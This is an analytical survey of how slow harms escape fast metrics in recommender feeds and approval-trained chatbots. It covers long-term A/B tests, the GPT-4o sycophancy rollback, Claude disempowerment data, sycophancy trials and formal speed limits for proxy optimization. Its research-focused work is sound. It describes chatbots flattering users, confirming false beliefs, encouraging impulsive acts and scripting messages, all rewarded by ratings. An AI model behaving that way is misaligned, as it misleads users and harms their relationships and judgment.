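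Sometimes a change's early effect is the opposite of its late effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what companies have learned from long tests, reports that when Facebook began sending people only the notifications it considered relevant, they spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the control group after a year. Cunningham and colleagues give two similar cases. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was above that of a holdback group. Facebook removed some of the quality criteria from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

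According to *Evaluating for the long term*, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the rest follows an exponential curve, as at Google, a two-week test would show 27% of the effect, a three-month test 88% and a six-month test 98%.

This is enough to reverse a test's result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change immediately reduces use by 1%, but people gradually come to like the product better, which eventually adds 2%. Use is down by about 0.5% after two weeks, level after a month, and up by 0.75% after three months. A company that drops anything with a negative result at two weeks would drop this change and launch one with the opposite effects, which slowly drives people away. If the company launches something every two weeks, it will have made about six more changes by the time the first one's effect has mostly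 settled.

Reversals are probably uncommon. Most participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days, but not in sign. In a Netflix experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about two months' worth of improvements to the recommendation algorithm raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%, and the effect held steady or grew for as long as the test ran. Ranking by predicted engagement also keeps people on a platform in the long run. When Facebook and Instagram gave users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

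People outside the companies know very little about these delays. The team behind a news research platform wrote in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) that it knew of little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to have its effect, or how long the effect lasts afterwards.

### Why retention can miss harm

All of the tests above count more use later as a success. The usual long-term measure is retention, or how much people keep coming back. It is a better proxy than session length because opening an app is a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. But retention shows only that people prefer the app to whatever else they would be doing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users whose visits are worth 1 come back just as reliably as users whose visits are worth 4.

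It may not even show that, since people also open apps on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who comes across a platform's video in a friend's message never got to decide whether to visit, and a notification probably works in much the same way. An app can also gradually replace someone's friends and hobbies, which leaves them less to go back to and makes them more likely to stay. The data would therefore look the same for a compulsive user and a contented one.

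One way to measure an app's effects is to have people stop using it for a while. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a random subset to do so just before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated reported higher well-being. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

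Participants also used Facebook less after the experiment, and the price they asked for giving it up again had fallen by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* If the original price had accurately measured what Facebook was worth to them, a month without it should not have changed that price much. The researchers suspect that something like addiction was part of the reason, though people may have found other things to do. Compulsion did not explain all of their use, however. People still spent a lot of time on Facebook every day afterwards, and some relied on it for news or to escape isolation, according to a summary in LSE Business Review (2020).

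*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that studies in which people quit an app for four weeks don't simply measure the reverse of what years of use does. It cites an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that found an effect on users' political opinions when they switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, but found no effect when users switched the other way. If some effects don't reverse, removing a product will not reveal them, and researchers have to set up the comparison group before people are exposed. That is easy for a new feature and nearly impossible for an app that everyone has used for ten years. Studies of quitting also take one person off a platform while their friends stay on it, so they can't show what would happen if everybody left.

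Researchers have since applied the method to AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid people $80 to stop using it and aimed for 625 participants, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment of this size can show the effect of a whole product on people, but could hardly show that of a single update. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to ranking usually move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group.

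### Asking people what they want

Surveys can be much faster. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

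Surveyed users liked the tweets picked by Twitter's ranking slightly better overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (up 0.47) and hostility to the other political side (up 0.24), and people felt worse about the other side after reading its selection. Twitter's own tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site. A single survey was enough to show that, for political tweets, the ranking that kept people on Twitter longer didn't give them what they said they wanted.

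Milli and colleagues looked at a single moment, so they could not tell whether this does any lasting damage. They cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the feed algorithm on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not capture one of the slower routes to harm, in which writers learn what the algorithm rewards and produce more of it.

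Cunningham and colleagues set out most of the platforms' objections to relying on surveys. Few people answer, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. At one platform, these predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters a lot. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently, and on five-point scales it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5.

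Surveys also carry a risk of paternalism, because a company that wants to demote some kind of post can try out questions until a harmless-sounding one justifies it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Even honest answers can have unwelcome effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, the selection became less partisan, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

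But following behaviour isn't neutral either. An internal Meta document, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit against the company, compared two defaults for hiding like counts on posts. When hiding was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was the default. It is hard to tell from this what people want, and Meta is deciding for most of them whichever default it picks. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a version of the two-selves model to show that users can train an algorithm by refusing tempting items, but only if they plan far enough ahead. A small extra signal, such as a "not this" button, makes it much easier.

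The objections also apply more strongly to optimizing for survey answers than to collecting them. A correlation of 0.2 is poor for ranking individual posts, but a company needs only averages to check whether engagement and satisfaction are diverging. The average of 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys in this way, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control to check platforms' claims.

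Choosing what to ask users is harder. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major ranking change in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between those who got the change and a group held back from it for six months. That doesn't rule out harm, since a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos. Narrower questions seem to work better. When Instagram hid likes, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2%, while general well-being did not measurably change.

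### Putting a slow measure above a fast one

Large platforms already have a rough way to let slow measurements override fast ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which teams rank individual posts with a formula based on predicted clicks and quality, run tests of one or two weeks to decide whether to change the formula, and use a comparison with a holdback group over 6 to 12 months to judge whether they have met their goals. A team can therefore pass every launch test and still miss its goals at the end of the year. By then the holdback group differs from everyone else by a year of launches, so the comparison shows that something went wrong but not which change caused it.

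The slow measurements are also too scarce to set the formula directly, because it can have hundreds of terms and finding the weights that maximize retention would take far more long experiments than anyone can run. Companies instead look for quick signals that predict return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a search in which saving an item and engaging deeply with varied content held up as predictors. For several shallower signals, the correlation with return visits changed sign once the researchers accounted for how many items each person had seen.

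Meta (2022) describes randomly dropping half of certain Instagram notifications to learn what difference each one made. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reports that a newer system sends fewer and more varied notifications, and that people engage with a larger share of them. That is probably an improvement, but the share would also rise if Meta stopped sending the notifications people were least likely to open. Meta still describes the purpose of notifications as bringing people back to Instagram.

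Other measures of use would be more informative about harm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that put reminder videos into people's feeds for a week and then, over the following weeks, tracked their night-time use of the app separately from their total use. Night-time use is only a proxy too, but a rise in it would be a reason to ask whether people were losing sleep.

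## Measuring slow effects of chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies could run the same long tests as recommender companies, since they have enough users to keep some as a control group. But there is less published evidence on chatbots than on recommenders. The best-documented failure of a chatbot trained on approval lasted less than a week. Most randomized trials of everyday chatbot use last three to five weeks, and the studies that follow people for a year are observational.

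### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right.

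Automated tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

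It took five days to launch the update and withdraw it:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and on Friday it finished.
- Over the weekend, staff watched usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

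The updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

All four parts of the detection delay were short. The flattery began with the first reply, and with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, examples accumulated within hours. Tracing was easy because the behaviour had arrived with the update, and OpenAI still had the old version to go back to. (The true delay was somewhat longer than five days, because the people in the A/B test had met the new model earlier. They were the ones who liked it.)

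The episode shows that ratings and A/B tests can miss even a harm that becomes obvious in a weekend, but it provides very little evidence about harms that take a year to appear. Anyone could see the flattery by reading the replies, whereas a gradual loss of friends would not appear in any reply. Few people would connect that loss with a software update from the previous spring.

As remedies, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good. These are sensible changes, but a sycophancy test is a quick check for a harm the company now knows about.

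### What people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less obvious problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.) They focused on *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, Claude might confirm someone's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, declare a boyfriend toxic, or script every message in a courtship.

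One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, which is a lenient test with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

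Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. A model trained on those ratings would learn to have more such conversations unless another training signal counteracted them.

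The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. If people had acted on Claude's script or adopted its moral judgment, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately. But if people had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

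Expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for, so these users' poor ratings are unsurprising and don't show that ratings eventually correct themselves. The regret also had to appear in the same conversation. Someone who sends the message, loses a friend over it and never reopens the chat may leave a thumbs-up. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

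The study's main limitation is that it treats each conversation separately. Suppose everybody has one conversation a day for a year. Then a rate of 0.076% could mean that 1 person in 1,300 has a severe conversation every day, or that 28% of people have one each. A company would want to respond very differently in those two cases.

The study also mostly measures potential for harm. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Those figures are probably too low, because most people have no reason to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

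### From one conversation to four weeks

To find out how chatbots affect people, researchers have to assign the chatbots at random and then wait. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports an experiment that met the first requirement. In it, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. For a random half, the researchers set up the chatbot to affirm the user's actions.

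After eight rounds of conversation, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about imaginary conflicts, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on people's judgments and intentions.

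This is good causal evidence that the answer people prefer can also make them less willing to repair a conflict. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes, so nobody knows how many of the conflicts lasted longer. The chatbot and the researchers also heard only one side, so some participants may have been right.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each, then followed up two to three weeks later. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

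Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The early measurement looked worse than the late one, so a fast signal can exaggerate a harm as well as hide it.

The trial doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every participant talked to one. It also filtered out potentially harmful replies, and a single conversation is a small dose.

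In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an app that acts as a friend or partner, or to play word games as a control group. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The researchers found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. That is mildly reassuring, but a simple comparison between two groups of about 90 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations.

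People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots influence people's social lives by seeming humanlike. They didn't randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

A larger three-week trial did find an effect on how people felt about their social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.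 The sycophantic group had also become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The sycophantic group did not differ measurably from the neutral group in how much time they spent with other people, how well understood they felt by them, or how much intellectual humility they showed. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the satisfaction result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A longer study would be worth running, because people's sense that the chatbot understood them was still rising over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

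Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned whether they typed or spoke and what kind of topic they discussed. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

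Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which is probably the result that worries people most. The analysis controlled for their initial loneliness, but participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may well have chatted more.

After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who spoke to ChatGPT were a little less lonely than those who typed. But speaking also made people spend more time using it, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can bias the result.

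The clearest benefit comes from an AI app designed to support students' well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of the app at several institutions. Students who used it showed very small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging relative to the control group, with standardized effects of 0.03 and 0.04. A cheap app with small benefits can still be worth having. The trial suggests that AI can help when designers aim for well-being, but it is weak evidence about a general chatbot trained on approval.

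### Following people for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of one year later. Heavy use in the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being in the second (standardized coefficient −0.03). It did predict heavy use in the second survey, when heavy users had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The indirect links from early use to later well-being were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03.

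Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. They may be right, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people may equally have lost touch with their friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Also, 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

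Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of surveys. They identified users who mentioned "my Replika", collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first joined a Replika forum, and compared the changes with those of similar users who had no AI companion. Replika users' language showed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts afterwards, but also more expression of grief and more interest in other people. In interviews with 18 users of companion chatbots, some described emotional support and practice at socializing, and others described over-reliance and withdrawal.

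A comparison with matched users is better than no comparison, but people may start using Replika because of a bereavement or a breakup, which would affect their posts whatever the chatbot did. Matching on earlier posts can't fully remove that problem if the event happens shortly before the first visit to the forum.

| Study | Last measurement | Comparison | Main result | Causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
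| Cheng and colleagues | Same session | Affirming or non-affirming chatbot | Less willing to make amends | Yes, for intentions |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or talk about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being | Yes, for one conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect | Yes, but the trial was small |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction down 0.20 standard deviations | Yes, on an exploratory measure |
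| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | No group without a chatbot | Slightly less loneliness overall, more among heavy users | No, for either result |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Heavier and lighter users | Tiny indirect links to lower well-being | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 year after joining a forum | Matched Reddit users | More language of loneliness and suicidal thoughts, more social focus | Weak |

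None of the long studies are randomized, so nobody can yet say whether a year with a sycophantic chatbot does lasting damage. The randomized trials are all short, and they mostly measure averages, which would hardly change if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand.

### Tracing a harm to one version

Another difficulty with a one-year trial of a chatbot is that the chatbot would change during the year. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, often combining many smaller changes, so someone who used the model throughout its first year would have talked to six versions. If they were lonelier by the end, any of the six versions, or the combination, could be the cause.

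To isolate the effect of one update, OpenAI would have to keep one random group of users on the old version and another on the new one for a year, while everyone else received later updates. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, it would soon be running five pairs of groups at once. A single holdback group would be easier to run, but could not separate the effects of individual updates.

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Even with more than 500,000 rated conversations, they could not determine the cause. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 is an obvious possible cause because it roughly coincided with the sharp rise. But the increase continued gradually over several months, and a new model's effect should have appeared at once. People may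 also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too.

Outside researchers face a further delay. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and their paper came out in November 2025. By then OpenAI had revised the model several times, so any warning in the paper would have been about an older version.

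### Is alignment myopic?

Training on approval assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will be good for them, an assumption Denton and colleagues criticize as alignment myopia. The experiments on sycophancy give good reason to doubt it. Evidence of lasting damage is much weaker, and Denton and colleagues sometimes overstate it. They claim that AI can contribute to "long-term social withdrawal and loneliness," but one of their sources, Fang and colleagues' trial, lasted four weeks and did not randomize how much people used the chatbot.

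AI companies can reply that they no longer train on approval alone. They also use written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow an explicit list of them. But written principles are not enough to prevent sycophancy, since OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it before the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic. Sycophancy had been under better control until the update's new mixture of rewards weakened the main reward signal, so the weight given to each signal matters a great deal.

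Denton and colleagues object that principles, too, are usually applied to one output at a time. Sharma and colleagues tested something close to this. They took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and gave it 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgment. For each prompt, Claude wrote up to 32 answers and the reward model picked its favourite. Choosing from more answers made the winning answer neither much more nor much less disempowering. So this reward model did not share users' apparent taste for such answers, but did not correct for it either. (The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent.)

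Principles can also do only so much about slow harms, because somebody has to think of a harm before writing a rule against it. It is easy to write "Don't flatter people" but hard to write a rule against whatever turns out to make people lonely after a year.

Another reply is that nobody agrees on what well-being is, so companies have nothing better than preferences to aim for. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that the definition is contested, and point out that well-being can't just mean feeling good, since people willingly go through childbirth and hard training. They suggest measuring narrower things, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their own goals. Developers would have to wait for these results, or use a shortcut such as hindsight simulation, in which raters see a predicted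 outcome before they judge the advice.

Regret is an attractive measure because it leaves the judgment to the user, but it can fail in the worst cases. Most of the people who had acted on a false belief that Claude confirmed expressed no regret, and some thanked Claude.

I expect most users would object that it is paternalistic for a company to overrule them when they like these answers. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

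Wanting a sympathetic listener is not obviously a mistake, and some people might accept a 0.19-point drop in social satisfaction to have one, if the effect is real. But the participants' choice doesn't show that they would, because they made it after a few minutes and nobody had told them about such a drop.

Anderson and colleagues propose to avoid paternalism by making long-term well-being an optional mode. Users could pick a *concierge* that does what they ask, a *collaborator* that thinks with them, or a *coach* that challenges them, and could overrule the coach at any time. This seems better than imposing one personality on everyone, especially since users have complained both when ChatGPT was too affirming and when it became colder. But the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one. It would also be hard to tell whether the coach worked unless the company first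 offered the mode to a random group, because people who ask for criticism differ from people who don't.

Paternalism is a weaker objection to slowing optimization than to changing what a chatbot optimizes for. A company that waits for slow measurements can track loneliness, regret and time spent with friends without first deciding which matters most. Users would still get the answers they like, but later. If the measurements showed harm, the company would then have to decide whether to overrule its users.

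## Working out a safe speed of optimization

A company that waits for slow measurements still has to choose how fast its optimizer may run in the meantime. Mathematicians have proved results for several simplified cases, and in most of them the safe speed is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. No theorem gives the safe speed for a real product.

### A model with two attributes

Suppose that a chatbot's designers care about users' approval, a, and users' well-being, w, and count them equally, so that utility is U = a + w. The designers can't have as much as they like of both, which the model expresses as a² + w² = 100, with w never below 0. (This is a cut-down version of an example about content recommendation by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.)

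The chatbot starts with approval a = 2 and well-being w = 9.8, so U = 11.8. Raising a from 2 to 3 lowers well-being by only 0.26, but raising it from 9 to 10 lowers well-being by 4.4. U peaks at 14.1, when a = w = 7.07. At a = 10, well-being is zero and U is 10, lower than at the start.

Training increases a at a constant speed. The designers can measure approval immediately but well-being only with a six-month delay, so the latest U they can calculate is six months old. They stop training when they see U fall.

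At a speed of 1 a month, the chatbot passes the best point after five months. The designers find out after eleven, by which time a has been at 10 for three months. Slower speeds turn out better:

| Increase in a per month | Month in which they stop | Final a | Final U | Average U over the first 57 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
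| 0.1 | 57 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 13.4 |

At speed v, the designers stop 6v past the best point, unless a reaches 10 first. Any speed above about 0.45 a month leaves users worse off than at the start. Below that, each further slowdown helps less. Slowing from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 1.2 to the final utility, while slowing from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.2 and takes another 25 months. Over the first 57 months as a whole, 0.2 a month does better than 0.1 because users get most of the improvement sooner.

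Another assumption of the model is that the designers can stop but can't go back. If well-being instead recovered as soon as approval came down again, designers who move at 1 a month could see the fall in month 11, look up where the peak was, and return to it by month 14. Their average over the 57 months would be 13.8, higher than in any row of the table. The case for a pace limit therefore depends on harm that outlasts its cause. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a rollback doesn't repair a friendship that someone lost while using the new version.

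### Why a fixed proxy eventually costs utility

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the general problem. In their model, a human (any designer) relies on a robot (any AI system) to change the world. The world's state is a list of L attributes, and the human's utility rises with each one. A resource constraint forces trade-offs among the attributes, and each has a lowest possible value. The human can't write down everything that matters, so the robot's proxy objective covers only J of the L attributes.

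Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every attribute the human left out of the proxy is at its lowest value there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little further, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. In the two-attribute model, this state is the point where w = 0.

That state could still be better than the start. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it isn't, called *compactness*. Roughly, compactness means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually arrives at a state that is either impossible or bad. If it holds, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below whatever level one cares to name. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to produce compactness, given a few technical conditions. (In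 the two-attribute model w can't fall below 0, so the loss stops at U = 10.)

Their recommender example has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. They simulated it with each possible pair of attributes as the proxy. Every time, utility rose, levelled off, and ended lower than it began.

All of this is about a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human look at the world at regular intervals of length δ and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. To choose the proxy, the human needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility it adds per unit of resources it uses up:

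sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C measures the use of resources. In the two-attribute model, the sensitivities are 1/(2a) for approval and 1/(2w) for well-being. Approval is therefore the right thing to pursue until a = 7.07, and well-being is the right thing after that.

Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy within some neighbourhood of the current state is also a gain in utility. Proposition 4 uses this result to set a speed limit. If the robot's speed stays below ε and the time between updates is δ, the robot can travel at most ε × δ before the next update. If everything within that distance of the current state lies inside the safe neighbourhood, the human is sure to be better off at the next update. The human then picks new attributes and repeats the process until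 the most sensitive ones are equally sensitive.

Several assumptions make this work:

- The robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. A robot without this restriction might wreck something valuable for a negligible gain. The only way for the human to rule that out is to switch it off immediately and get nothing.
- The human sees the current state, and knows which attributes are most sensitive there.
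- The robot accepts each new proxy and lets the human switch it off.
- Utility has diminishing returns and the use of resources has rising costs, both without sudden jumps.

A company that steers by ratings fails the second assumption, since the current state includes harms that nobody can see yet.

### Adding the delay

Suppose that the human sees each state only after a delay of τ. Just before an update, the human's latest information is then τ + δ old, and the world may have moved by ε(τ + δ) since. If r is the radius of the safe neighbourhood, keeping the world inside it requires

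ε = r / (τ + δ).

This formula is a heuristic that extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument to late observations, which their proofs don't cover. It has the same form as the cafeteria's pace limit, which required the speed times the detection delay to stay under 24 kcal, but here the limit has a justification, because beyond r a better score no longer guarantees a better outcome. For a language model, the distance could be d, the square root of the KL divergence.

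With r = 10 and weekly updates, the limit is 10 a week if there is no delay. A delay of 51 weeks lowers it to 10/52, or about 0.19 a week. Updating daily instead of weekly would then raise the limit by less than 2%, while halving the delay would nearly double it.

The formula treats r as a constant, but in the two-attribute model r shrinks as utility rises. From a = 2, utility stays above its starting level until a = 9.8, so r is 7.8. From a = 6 it stays above only until a = 8, so r is 2, and from a = 7 only until a = 7.14, so r is 0.14. With a six-month delay and frequent updates, these radii limit the change in a to 1.3, 0.33 and 0.02 a month.

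The formula is safe only if it uses the smallest r that the optimizer could encounter before anyone can react. This makes the early stages slower than they appear to need to be, but starting at 1.3 a month and slowing down as reports come in would be too fast. At that speed, a reaches 9.8 just as the first report on the effects of training arrives, and the whole gain has been lost by then.

The formula is too strict close to the best point. Because r approaches zero there, an optimizer that followed the formula would never reach that point, even though overshooting it by 0.6 lowers utility by only 0.06. A more practical method is to decide how much loss is tolerable and set r to the overshoot that causes it. If the designers will accept a loss of 0.25, they can overshoot by 1.2. Dividing 1.2 by six months gives 0.2 a month, the speed with the best average in the table.

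### Correcting an error with old measurements

Control engineers have studied a related problem for decades. Let x be an error that somebody wants to remove, such as the amount by which users' loneliness exceeds a target. Each month they correct a fraction k of the error, but they can only measure the error as it was τ months ago. In symbols,

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ).

What happens depends on the product kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possibilities, measuring time in units that make k equal to 1:

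- If kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the error shrinks steadily to zero.
- If kτ is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the error overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die out.
- If kτ is more than π/2, the swings grow without limit.

The stability condition is therefore k < π/(2τ), as in *An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024). With a 12-month delay, the company can correct at most about 13% of the error per month, or about 3% if it wants to avoid swings entirely. At 20% a month, it would still be responding to loneliness from a year earlier long after the problem had gone, and would push hard in the wrong direction.

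Correcting more than 3% a month is not even faster in the long run. The equation implies that errors die out soonest when kτ is exactly 1/e. With a higher correction rate, the error first reaches zero sooner, but it then overshoots and takes longer to die out.

The limit of π/2 on kτ applies when the delay and k are both constant. *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky, 2026) reviews the limits for other cases. If the delay and k vary over time, the limit drops to 3/2. If the correction combines several measurements with different delays and changing weights, it drops to 1, or about 8% a month for delays of up to 12 months. Companies that use surveys, retention and holdback groups together are probably closest to this case. The limits of 3/2 and 1 are both sharp, so no larger number would be safe in every case.

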